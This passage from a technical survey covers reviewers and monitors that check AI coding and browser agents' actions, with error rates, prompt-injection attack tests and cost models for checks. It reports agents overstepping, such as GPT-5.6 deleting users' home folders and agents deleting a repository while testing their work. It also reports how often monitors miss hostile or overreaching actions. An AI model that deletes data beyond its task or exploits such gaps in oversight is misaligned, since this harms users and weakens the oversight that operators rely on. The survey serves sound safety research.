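Auto-review denied 0.9% of the requests that users had approved. That is its false-positive rate on those requests if all the approvals were right, but people approve prompts readily, so some of the denials may have been correct.

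OpenAI's 90.3% isn't comparable to auto mode's 83% on real overreach, because OpenAI's cases were synthetic and may be easier to catch than real ones. The 99.3% covers attacks that run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. It drops to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't serious, and that researchers often agreed with the reviewer.

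These figures exclude actions inside the sandbox, which the reviewer never checks. Codex can still delete a project's files there, so much depends on where the user sets the sandbox boundary. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes using Auto-review together with a list of permitted websites, fixed rules for particular commands, and logs that the company's security team can search.

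In July 2026, OpenAI investigated a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. In a statement reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), an OpenAI employee said this happened most often when users gave Codex full access without the sandbox or Auto-review. The model mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while trying to set up a temporary folder. The statement doesn't establish that Auto-review would have stopped the deletions, but a sandbox that limits where commands can write would have protected most of those files.

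### The User Alignment Critic in Chrome

Google designed the reviewer for Chrome's agent mainly to resist prompt injection, because a browser agent reads web pages that anyone could have written. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes this reviewer, the User Alignment Critic, as a separate Gemini model that checks whether each action the planner has chosen serves the user's stated goal. If the user wants a T-shirt, adding one to the cart fits the goal, but opening the user's email probably doesn't.

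The critic sees only metadata about the proposed action and no unfiltered web content, so text on a hostile page can't reach it directly. If it rejects an action, it gives the planner feedback to use in making a new plan. After repeated failures, the planner can return control to the user. A variant of the critic decides whether a new website is relevant to the task before the agent may open it.

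Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planner, but argues that approving or rejecting an action is a simpler job. How much context the critic lacks depends on what the metadata contains, which Google hasn't described in detail. If it includes only the type of action and the website, the critic couldn't tell the right T-shirt from the wrong one.

Chrome leaves the most consequential decisions to people. It asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site, which Chrome recognizes from a fixed list, or signs in with a saved password. The agent should also stop before it makes a purchase or sends a message. *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, August 2026) describes the same design, with a critic that receives only metadata and a person who approves high-stakes steps. Neither account gives error rates, so the critic's accuracy can't be compared with that of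 the other two reviewers.

| | Auto mode | Auto-review | User Alignment Critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reviews | Most actions other than reading and project edits | Requests to leave the sandbox | Each proposed browser action |
| Agent's explanations | Hidden | Visible updates only | Not specified |
| Tool results or web pages | Hidden, apart from selected facts | Included where relevant | Hidden |
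| Published error rates | Yes | Yes | No |

### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code and Codex under prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios in which hostile text was meant to make the agent leak data, commit fraud or do something similar, and ran each ten times. The results below are the shares of attacks that succeeded.

| | No reviewer | With reviewer |
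|---|---:|---:|
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, so the test shows very little about how well auto mode's reviewer works. It is more informative about Auto-review, which reduced successful attacks by about 70%. This is much weaker than the 99.3% in OpenAI's own tests, though the attacks and settings were different. The test used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, without the safeguards in each company's own browser tools.

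Even with zero successes in 72 scenarios, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could be vulnerable. Willison (2026) welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

The Codex figure is also out of date. Anthropic notes that OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before the comparison appeared, which could change the results. *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (Vaughan, 2026) reports an August 5 update with stricter review defaults for models with strong hacking abilities.

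Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode's reviewer more directly by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used the successful attacks to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo then tried a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks the earlier version would have missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version would have caught. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the attacks were far more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted.

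### Showing the reviewer what a command does

The effects of some commands aren't clear from their text. `make clean` normally deletes temporary files that can be regenerated, but what it deletes depends on instructions in a project file. If those instructions are wrong, the command can delete the source code. A reviewer that reads only the conversation and the command can't tell whether that will happen.

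Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built Caper, a system that runs an agent's command before review, in a sandbox that can be restored to its earlier state. Ordinary software records which files the command changed, which protected files it read and which network connections it attempted. A reviewer then receives a short report of these effects. If it approves, the system keeps the result. Otherwise, the system restores the sandbox and gives the agent the reason.

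To test this, Wu and colleagues wrote 102 tasks in which the user asks the agent to run a project tool that also destroys a file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking a twin is always a false alarm. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, an open model, and the reviewers in the table ran on GPT-5.6 Luna.

| | Tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
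|---|---:|---:|
| No reviewer | 71.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper's reviewer, conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Conversation and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Auto mode normally runs on Claude models, so its row doesn't describe the product as most people use it. But a better model would have the same difficulty if the harmful behavior never appeared in what it read. Without the report, Caper's own reviewer prevented much more harm only by also blocking most of the safe twins.

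Having a model predict the effects reduced harm further but left false alarms unchanged, because the reviewer was still unsure whether the predictions were right. Only the observed effects reduced both harm and false alarms. This is a drawback for the emulated tools described earlier, at least when a reviewer has to decide whether to block an action.

The advantage was smaller on 682 tasks from SABER, an existing benchmark that covers a wider range of harms. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 10.0% when Caper replaced its reviewer. The first set of tasks suits Caper especially well, since Wu and colleagues built it around effects that aren't visible in the command.

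These results are compatible with Anthropic's finding that a reviewer does better with less information, because the kind of information matters. Anthropic had added the agent's messages and raw tool results, whereas Caper adds a record that ordinary software produces. When Caper's reviewer saw only the command and the observed effects, without the conversation, harm fell to 1.0% and the reviewer blocked none of the safe twins. Outside this test, a reviewer would still need the user's request to judge whether a deletion was wanted.

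With the report, reviews took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without it. The sandbox added half a second to each approved command. The report raised the average price per task from 1.7 to 1.9 cents.

The main limit is that a trial run can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox. Caper therefore turns off the network during the run, so the reviewer sees that a command tried to contact a server but not what the server would have done.

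## Checking before, during and after execution

Caper, the sandbox system from the previous section, reviews a command after running it but before keeping its effects. Most checkers have to work at a single point, which determines what evidence they have. Before the Captain America program runs, a checker has the code, the tools' contracts and the current database. While the program runs, the checker can also read what the models return, including "USA" as the birthplace of all four actors. After the program finishes, the checker can find four characters without an actor in the new rows, but those rows are already in the database.

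A later check therefore has better evidence but can prevent less harm. This matters more when the agent's actions are hard to undo. Much of the research uses programming tasks, where undoing actions is usually easy.

### Repair after running the code

The usual alternative to checking a plan in advance is to run it and let the model fix what goes wrong. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version called Self-Debug. A model writes a program, and software runs it on tests. The model then explains its code, reads the test results and writes a new version. The loop ends when the program passes or after ten rounds, though most successful repairs took no more than three.

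Test results made a large difference. GPT-4's success rate at translating 560 functions from C++ to Python rose from 77.3% to 90.4% with test results, but only to 78.0% when it had to find its errors by explaining the code without running it. On 500 short Python problems, its score rose from 72.8% to 80.4% with test results and to 76.0% without them. The translation result somewhat overstates the benefit, because the tests used for feedback also determined the final score. On the Python problems, the model saw only one of the three tests for each problem.

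Between 60% and 70% of the successful repairs fixed wrong outputs rather than crashes. Tests with known answers can expose such errors, but Self-Debug had no such tests when it performed worse than the checklist critic.

To be worth using, repair also has to work better than starting again. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) compared the two using the same number of programs. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs for a problem and repaired each failure once, its success rate was 5% higher than with 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two programs and repaired each up to ten times, its success rate was 3% lower than with 22 fresh ones. The main weakness was in diagnosing errors. A third of GPT-4's repairs passed the tests when it relied on its own explanation, and 52.6% passed when a human programmer explained the error.

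*How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) tested seven newer models and found that the choice between repair and fresh attempts still depends on the model. Programs that ran but failed a test were the hardest to repair. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), all four models improved on 32 hard problems when they received error messages and details of failed tests. Those were the problems that models had failed most often, so further attempts alone would probably have raised the scores somewhat.

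In all these experiments, faulty programs could run without doing harm, and tests with known answers were available. Usually, when an agent writes to a live database, each attempt takes effect and the agent has no test to show that, for example, Steve Rogers should have an actor.

### Seventeen ways to add a check

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared designs for checking an agent's work at several points. They used seven coding models from the Qwen, GLM, DeepSeek, Kimi and MiniMax families and about 30 tasks from each of two benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench, an agent uses shell commands to complete tasks such as setting up a web server. In SWE-bench Verified, it works on problems from real software projects. Each model was to attempt each task three times with each design.

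The 17 designs work as follows:

- Two add an instruction at the start to run the finished work and inspect its output.
- Three send reminders to do this during the work, either after each edit or every third turn.
- Eight stop the agent when it tries to finish. Five of these ask it to reread or run its work. The other three tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, whether or not this is true.
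- Four give the finished work to a separate critic, Qwen3.7-Plus, which can send it back once for revision.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "completion gates" for the eight designs that stop the agent from finishing. Unlike the gates in earlier sections, these don't block any action.

The table shows the range of average changes within each group, in percentage points. The costs are relative to the same agents without an added check. The last column shows how many times a model's score on a benchmark fell.

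| Type of check | Terminal-Bench | Cost | SWE-bench | Cost | Scores that fell |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Instructions | +1.2 to +3.3 | 1.03–1.08× | −1.1 to +3.9 | 0.93–0.94× | 9 of 28 |
| Reminders | +3.5 to +5.4 | 0.90–1.12× | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.85–0.89× | 11 of 42 |
| Gates that ask for a recheck | +0.7 to +4.8 | 1.13× for the best | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.20× for the best | 22 of 70 |
| Gates that reject the work | +2.1 to +6.0 | 1.60–1.76× | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.48–1.56× | 5 of 42 |
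| Separate critic | +5.9 to +9.5 | 1.13–1.25× | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.00–1.04× | 5 of 56 |

The separate critic did best overall. Its most effective version raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench from 55.1% to 64.6%. It added little cost, partly because the critic is cheaper to run than most of the coding models.

On SWE-bench, the best critic design beat the best completion gate by only 0.4 points, so its main advantage there was its lower price. That gate signaled only that the agent's work had failed, not what was wrong, so much of the benefit of a check may come from making the agent keep working. On Terminal-Bench, the critic's lead over the best gate was larger, at 3.5 points.

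Reminders look like a reasonable choice when money is tight. Agents that didn't get them rarely tested an edit before making the next one. Adding reminders usually raised accuracy a little, and the agents wrote less text on average.

Small differences in the table mean little because there are so few tasks that one extra success in three attempts moves a model's score by a little over one point. Zhang and colleagues also selected tasks that left room for improvement, so the gains on the full benchmarks may differ.

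### What the critic did

The critic starts with a fresh conversation. It receives the task and the agent's changes, and it can run commands in the agent's sandbox. Its instructions are to list the requirements and test each one by running the finished work. It must work out the expected answers itself and must not change the agent's work.

In one task, MiniMax-M2.5 had to write a search pattern for dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. It tested its pattern and declared the task complete. The critic then tried a line with the date before the address, and the pattern found nothing because it only worked when the address came first. The agent corrected the pattern after reading the critic's report and passed the task.

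In another task, Qwen3.7-Max had to rewrite an old COBOL program in Python. The two versions gave the same output in the agent's own tests. When the critic tried a payment larger than the customer's balance, the Python version wrote a minus sign that the COBOL version did not, and the extra character broke the record's format.

The critic found both errors by running finished programs, so the study supports independent review but isn't evidence for checking plans before they run. All four critic designs could run the programs, so the results also don't show how well a critic would have done by reading alone. But the ability to run programs can't explain the whole gain, because the agents had it too, and their accuracy rose by at most 4.8 points when a completion gate prompted them to run their own work.

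Two of the critic designs also gave the critic the full record of the agent's work. This helped on Terminal-Bench but had no consistent effect on SWE-bench, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43%. On a third set of tasks, made up of 18 visual tasks such as games and dashboards, critics did better without the record. Human raters preferred the reviewed version of this visual work more often than the original, by 13 to 24 percentage points depending on the design. Most of that margin came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max. Without it, the average margin would have been about 4 to 13 points.

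Zhang and colleagues also tested additional review on Terminal-Bench, starting from a critic design that reached 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per attempt. A second round of review raised accuracy to 65.6% at $0.61. Four critics in a single round reached 65.8% at $0.62, because the agent received all their objections together and revised only once. These figures are averages, and some results fell, such as Kimi-K2.7-Code's, which dropped from 60.7% to 58.3% with the second round.

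### When checking made the result worse

Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse on Terminal-Bench with 10 of the 13 designs that had no separate critic. The largest drop for any model was 10.7 points, which occurred when DeepSeek V4-Flash had a gate that prompted it to run and check its work.

One reason is that a test can change the thing it tests. In one task, Kimi had to set up a code repository that published two branches as web pages. After it finished, a completion gate prompted it to run its work the way a user would. Kimi sent test text to both branches, left the text there and failed the task. In the comparison run without the gate, it restored the correct pages and passed.

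Qwen3.7-Max failed the same task after being told at the start to test its work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages. It tried to rebuild everything but didn't fully succeed.

Checking after execution can therefore need its own safeguards. The critic's instructions allowed only temporary test files outside the agent's work. Running the checks on a copy of the whole system would be safer still, especially if the real system holds customer data.

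In other cases, the agent checked the wrong thing. Kimi confirmed that a document compiled but not that all its word replacements were permitted synonyms. DeepSeek V4-Flash confirmed that a rewritten database query returned the right rows but not that it was fast enough. A correct objection can also come too late. GLM-5.2's critic found a real defect in a program, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before fixing it.

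### What access to the code adds

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that comments on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase. OpenAI researchers first gave GPT-5 only the changed lines, then added the whole repository and the ability to run code. With this access, GPT-5 found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms.

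So both recall and precision (the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct) improved. Changing only the instructions usually raises one and lowers the other. For example, a reviewer asked for every possible problem finds more bugs but also makes more false comments. Better evidence can improve both, as it did for Caper's reviewer. OpenAI added repository access and code execution at the same time, so its comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

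OpenAI then trained a dedicated reviewer and gave up some recall for precision, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that OpenAI's Codex agent writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. A change suggests that the comment was useful but doesn't prove it was right. These rates also don't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

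Trębacz and colleagues measured recall on bugs that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer found a large share of the serious bugs with a small fraction of the tokens that the code's author had used. As its token budget shrank, recall fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code, possibly because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so the reviewer may make some of the same mistakes as the writer. The test could not include bugs that nobody had found, so the true recall is unknown and probably lower. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

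A pull request is a convenient place for a check because the code is finished but not yet part of the product, so a reviewer can run it and reject it before it causes harm. When an agent issues refunds or edits a live database, its actions take effect immediately unless a developer adds a pause for checking.

### Holding the first change

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents*, created one in a system called SpecAgent. Their main aim was to save time by having a small model do most of the work and a large model review it. In the main tests, these were Qwen3.5-4B and a version of Qwen3.5 with about 100 times as many parameters. SpecAgent works as follows:

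1. The small model works on the task. Its lookups run immediately, so it bases each new step on real results.
2. When the small model proposes an action that would change something, the system holds that action. If it makes six lookups in a row without proposing a change, the system accepts them without review.
3. The large model reads the conversation and the new steps, including the held action. It reports how many steps it accepts, counting from the first. If it rejects one, it gives a reason and, where possible, a replacement.
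4. If the large model accepts every step, the held action runs.
5. Otherwise, the system discards the rejected step and everything after it, then runs the replacement. If there is no valid replacement, the large model gets another call to write the next step.

Suppose a customer wants a refund. The small model finds the customer, retrieves the order, checks the policy and then proposes an exchange. The large model accepts the three lookups, rejects the exchange and replaces it with a refund. It accepts any step that makes valid progress, even if it would have chosen a different one.

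The lookups have already run, so only the held action lacks a result. The critics that reviewed whole batches of unexecuted actions had much less information.

The table shows the share of tasks solved on airline and retail customer service, on long business workflows (AutomationBench) and on food delivery (VitaBench).

| | Small model alone | Large model alone | SpecAgent | SpecAgent's time relative to large model |
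|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Airline | 80.0% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 41% |
| Retail | 80.4% | 88.6% | 87.7% | 54% |
| AutomationBench | 6.8% | 15.2% | 10.5% | 57% |
| VitaBench | 34.0% | 48.0% | 44.5% | 69% |

On airline tasks, calls to the large model fell from about 14 to 3 per task. Total computation rose by 30–87%, because the large model had to reread the conversation at each review. The system was still faster because a model can read many tokens at once but writes them one at a time.

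The time saving depends on how the models run. Wang and colleagues also ran the small model on a local computer and called three large models over the internet. SpecAgent closed 53% to 75% of the gap between the small and large models and cut the cost of those calls by 19% to 41%. But it was no faster overall, because the local model took about as long per task as the online ones.

Wang and colleagues found that more frequent review lowered the success rate on retail tasks. They tried reviewing every stretch of lookups and, separately, holding replies to the customer, and each change more than tripled the calls to the large model. The success rate also fell, to 82.5%, when the large model accepted only the exact step it would have taken itself.

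SpecAgent never beat the large model working alone. The results therefore show that the first change is an efficient point to bring in a stronger model, but not that the review catches errors the stronger model would make itself. They also don't show how many wrong actions the review caught, because the large model wrote the replacements as well.

The system also depends on correctly separating tools that change something from those that don't. A lookup can leave traces in an outside service's logs, and a search query can reveal private information. In the customer-service tests, replies went out without review, although an agent can't take back a false promise to a customer.

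### Finding the first invalid call

SpecAgent checks a few steps at a time. A checker can also approve a whole plan before the first call. *Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects whether the agent finishes the task and whether every call along the way is valid.

Ordinary software finds the first invalid call by replaying the agent's calls from the starting state. For each call, it checks that the tool exists, the arguments fit, the values are available and the current state allows the action. If the call passes and the simulated system accepts it, the software updates the state and moves to the next call. The replay stops at the first failure, but the final result of the original run still counts.

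For example, an agent might try to delete a contact by giving a phone number where the tool requires the contact's ID. The system rejects the call, and the agent then looks up the ID and deletes the contact. The task succeeds even though the first call was invalid.

Rezaeian and colleagues compared agents that worked without a plan, with an unchecked plan, and with a plan that a language model had checked. The model looked for nonexistent tools, bad arguments, missing information and actions in the wrong order. It could reject up to five versions of the plan. If it rejected all five, the agent went ahead without an approved plan. These are the results with GPT-5.4:

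| | Berkeley function calls: all calls valid | Solved | ToolSandbox: all calls valid | Solved | Airline and retail: all calls valid | Solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No plan | 69% | 61% | 74% | 59% | 95% | 43% |
| Unchecked plan | 47% | 94% | 48% | 69% | 93% | 51% |
| Checked plan | 94% | 94% | 94% | 63% | 93% | 46% |

On the first two benchmarks, the check removed most of the invalid calls. The effect was larger for Llama 4 Maverick, an older open model. On the Berkeley tasks, the share of its runs in which every call was valid rose from 5% to 88%.

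The check had much less effect on the number of tasks solved. With an unchecked plan, GPT-5.4 made an invalid call in 106 of 200 Berkeley runs but still solved the task in 88% of those. Many of these calls probably failed cleanly, and the agent then tried something else. A call that was valid but wrong, such as deleting the wrong contact, would not have counted as an error, so invalid calls are a poor measure of silent failures.

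The check had no clear benefit on the airline and retail tasks. Nearly all of GPT-5.4's runs already contained only valid calls, so there was little to improve. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that plans also go out of date when a customer's answers change what the agent should do.

They repeated these tasks, giving every version of the agent the same first plan. Checking up to five plans with GPT-5.4 added about 40,700 tokens and 177 seconds per task. The share of runs with only valid calls rose by 0.6 points, well within the range of chance, and the share of tasks solved didn't change. When GPT-4.1 did the checking, the share of tasks solved fell by 8.5 points. It also fell by 7.3 points when the software told the agent that its plan had passed a check that was never run. Perhaps an agent follows an "approved" plan too closely, even after the customer's answers have made it unsuitable.

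### Which errors suit which timing

It is usually best to run a check as soon as there is enough evidence for it, as long as that is before any change that is hard to undo.

| Error | When to check | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bad syntax, unknown tool or wrong argument type | Before the plan runs | The code and the contracts are enough |
| Wrong tool or wrong data flow | Before the plan runs, then on the result | A critic or a mock run can find many of these errors, but real results expose more |
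| Bad output from a tool | During the run, before saving anything | The value doesn't exist earlier |
| Broken database rule | Just before the write | The check needs the actual values and the current data |
| Action beyond the request | Just before the action | A later check may be too late |
| Faulty program or document | After the work, before release | A critic can run it and test unusual cases |

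A system could make most of these checks on the short film program in the first section by pausing before its last line, because no earlier line changes the database.

This doesn't work if an outside service malfunctions only when the action runs, as the people-search service did when it didn't apply a filter. A search changes nothing, so checking the results afterward is soon enough. But if a service didn't apply a filter to a deletion, a check of the plan could miss the fault, and a check of the result would come after the records were gone.

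## When a check is worth its cost

Even a well-timed check can cost more than the errors it prevents. Whether it is worth running depends on seven quantities. In the table, the recall and false-positive rate are Anthropic's March 2026 measurements for auto mode, and the other values are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---:|
| p | Share of actions that are wrong | 2% |
| r | Recall | 83% |
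| f | False-positive rate | 0.4% |
| L | Loss from a wrong action that runs | $20 |
| d | Cost of repairing a wrong action the checker caught | $0.50 |
| b | Cost of blocking an acceptable action | $0.50 |
| k | Cost of checking one action | $0.02 |

Without a check, wrong actions cost an average of pL per action. With one, the developer pays for the check itself, the errors it misses, the repair of those it catches, and the false blocks:

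k + p(1 − r)L + prd + (1 − p)fb

The check pays when this total is less than pL, which simplifies to:

pr(L − d) > k + (1 − p)fb

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the cost of checking plus the cost of false blocks. In the example, the check prevents about 32 cents of loss per action and costs about 2 cents. It would break even if a wrong action cost only $1.82. If one action in 1,000 were wrong instead of one in 50, a wrong action would have to cost $27 for the check to break even.

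Some errors aren't worth checking for because L − d is too small. The shell usually rejects a misspelled command option, so the loss is about the same as the effort of repair, and even a check that took no time or compute would gain almost nothing. For a deleted database, L − d is nearly the whole value of the data.

In auto mode, a false block usually leads to one retry, but it could lose a night's work if it stops an unattended run. Checks also vary widely in how much money and time they take. *Sherlock*, a 2025 study of multi-step agent workflows, found that a single verifier could multiply the cost by up to 53 and the running time by up to 29.

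Trębacz and colleagues use a similar formula for each comment from OpenAI's code reviewer. They multiply the chance that the comment is right by the cost it would save, then subtract the cost of having a person verify it and the expected damage from a false alarm.

### Errors over a long task

Suppose a task takes 100 actions and each has an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that no wrong action runs is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. With a checker that catches 83% of wrong actions, each action has a 0.34% chance of being wrong and still running. The chance that no wrong action runs rises to 0.9966¹⁰⁰, or about 71%, while the checker blocks about 0.4 correct actions per task on average. On a task of 500 actions, the same checker leaves only an 18% chance that no wrong action runs.

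These figures depend on errors being independent, which they usually aren't. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied labels for every step of software-engineering and computer-use runs. In software engineering, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Some of this clustering may come from tasks that are hard throughout, but agents also build on their own mistakes.

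When errors cluster, more tasks finish without any errors at the same average error rate. If 2% of actions are wrong overall but 40% of errors lead straight to another, about 29% of unchecked 100-action tasks would have no errors, compared with 13% if errors were independent. Clustering also makes early detection more valuable. If each error has a 40% chance of causing the next, catching the first prevents about 1.7 errors on average, including the first.

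The independence formula can be far off. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) tests agents on chains of dependent calls to online services. GPT-5.5 solved 94.9% of single subtasks, so the formula predicts a success rate of about 35% on chains of 20, but the model solved 72.7%. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't recheck every intermediate step of a chain. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates on tasks of different lengths also can't establish whether the risk of failure rises or falls during a task. Repeated runs of the same task provide better evidence of this.

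The checker's misses can be dependent too. The Captain America program left four characters without an actor because of one faulty lookup, and a checker that accepted the first of these rows would probably have accepted the other three. With four such errors per run, a checker with 83% recall misses the same number on average whether or not its misses are dependent. But it would miss all four in 17% of runs if it always gave them the same verdict, compared with fewer than 1 in 1,000 runs if it judged them independently.

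Recall also varies with the kind of error, so a checker with good average recall gives little protection on a task that keeps producing the kind it catches least often. Ji and colleagues found that auto mode let through 81% of overreaching actions when requests were deliberately vague. At that 19% recall, the chance of a clean run on the 100-action task would rise only from 13% to about 20%.

### What an alarm means when errors are rare

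The share of alarms that are correct is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). The table applies this formula to the rates for auto mode and for Althoubi's shell-command checker.

| Share of actions that are wrong | Correct alarms, auto mode (r = 83%, f = 0.4%) | Correct alarms, shell checker (r = 95.8%, f = 10%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| 80% | 99.9% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 81% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 17% | 1% |

Althoubi reports that 97.5% of the shell checker's alarms were correct, but four in five commands in that test were invalid. If an agent got only 2% of its commands wrong, about five in six alarms would be false.

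An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. At p = 2%, the shell checker raises about five false alarms for each correct one. Ignoring the resources the check uses, blocking is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong action, minus the effort of repair, is more than five times the harm from a false block. Most mistyped commands wouldn't do that much harm, which supports Althoubi's suggestion to warn about doubtful options instead of blocking them.

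*HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that check citations, similarly concludes that model-based checks are worth using mainly where errors are common or where a person filters the alarms. These checks cost about 100 times as much as rule-based ones, and many of their alarms are false when errors are rare.

A count of blocks is hard to interpret without these rates. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, include a block by auto mode, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But with a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 acceptable actions would have about a 10% chance of at least one block. Someone would have to examine a sample of the blocks to estimate how many were correct.

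### Which check to run first

Deterministic checks that use few resources and raise few false alarms should usually come first. When k and f are both close to zero, so is the right side of the cost formula, and the check is worth running even if it catches only a small share of the errors. The syntax and existence tests for shell commands are close to this ideal.

Software checks can't catch every unsafe action, though. Rahman and colleagues found 65 unsafe actions in their agents' runs, three quarters of them irreversible. A scan for suspicious text patterns missed 77% of these actions. Critic models can look for the ones that software misses, and a developer can save money by giving them only the actions that software can't settle. *CARE* (2026) describes a checker for shell commands in which software blocks the clear cases and a model decides the doubtful ones. In one example, the software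 flagged a harmless deployment to another machine, and the model allowed it.

Auto mode applies the same principle to its two model calls. If 2% of actions are wrong, the error rates of its fast first stage mean that the developer pays for careful reasoning on only about a tenth of the actions it reviews.

The order of the checks also affects how the later ones perform. Suppose deterministic checks remove half of the errors, so that about 1% of the remaining actions are wrong instead of 2%. With auto mode's rates, the share of a critic's alarms that are correct would fall from 81% to about 68%. Its recall would probably fall too, because the remaining errors are harder to catch.

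Developers also have to decide whether a later check can allow an action that an earlier one blocked. If it can, false alarms fall but misses rise, as they did with auto mode's second stage. If either check can block an action on its own, fewer errors get through but the false alarms from both checks add up.

People are the most expensive checkers. If someone who earns $60 an hour spends 30 seconds on each approval, a review costs 50 cents. Anthropic's paid testers rejected 13.6% of dangerous commands. If reviewers catch the same share of wrong actions, and 2% of actions are wrong, reviewing every action pays only if a wrong action costs at least $184 more than its repair, even without false alarms. If earlier checks send reviewers only doubtful actions, and half of those are wrong, the figure drops to about $7. People may also pay more attention when they see fewer prompts. In the illustration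 from OpenAI, only three of 10,000 actions reached the user, few enough to review each one carefully.

### Two checkers that miss the same errors

A second checker helps only by catching errors the first one missed. In the cost formula, p becomes the share of errors left over, and r becomes the second checker's recall on those errors. That recall can be much lower than its overall recall.

Anthropic's testers rejected 13.6% of all dangerous commands, but only 5% of those that auto mode missed. If 2% of an agent's actions were wrong, reviewers like these would have to check nearly 8,800 actions to catch one more error. At 50 cents per review, that would cost about $4,400.

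The same problem affects panels of models. If n judges have equal error rates and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, their votes carry about as much information as this number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine models, which made them equivalent to only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one item in the whole test. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent votes.

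The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) had a lower correlation, 0.206, and together were worth about 3.5 independent votes. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds did not eliminate their shared errors. *JuryProbe* (2026) checks the riskiest acceptances against outside evidence instead of adding judges.

### Estimating risk and deciding what to do

A critic that approves or blocks actions both estimates how likely an action is to be wrong and decides whether that risk is acceptable. Costs should affect only the decision. *When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett et al., 2026) tested whether models keep the estimate and the decision separate.

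The experiment used 720 proposed code changes, two for each of 360 software issues. One change in each pair had passed the project's tests and the other had failed. Four reviewers, based on DeepSeek, Grok, Mistral and GPT-5.5 models, read the changes without running them. A fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, acted as a monitor and gave each change a separate risk score.

If accepting a bad change does C times as much harm as rejecting a good one, it is best to reject a change whenever its chance of failure is at least 1 / (C + 1). When both errors are equally harmful, the threshold is 50%. When accepting a bad change is ten times as harmful, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9.1%.

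When Kudum and colleagues changed the cost ratio in the prompt from one-to-one to ten-to-one, and the threshold with it, the reviewers' estimates for the same change moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average. Some of this was ordinary variation between runs, but for three of the four reviewers the shift was clearly larger than that. Three reviewers lowered their estimates on average, which made them more likely to accept bad changes even though the prompt now assigned a higher cost to doing so. The Mistral reviewer often gave the threshold itself as its estimate.

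The reviewers' decisions were correspondingly poor, costing between 1.37 and 3.74 per issue. Rejecting every change would have cost 1, because each issue had one good change. GPT-5.5 had the worst result, although its risk estimates were the best of the four when the prompt didn't mention costs.

Kudum and colleagues then had the reviewer estimate the risk without seeing the costs, and used ordinary software to combine that estimate with the monitor's score and apply the threshold. With equal costs, this system accepted 58% to 68% of the changes and did better than rejecting everything. At a cost ratio of ten to one, it rejected every change, as did versions that used only the reviewer or only the monitor.

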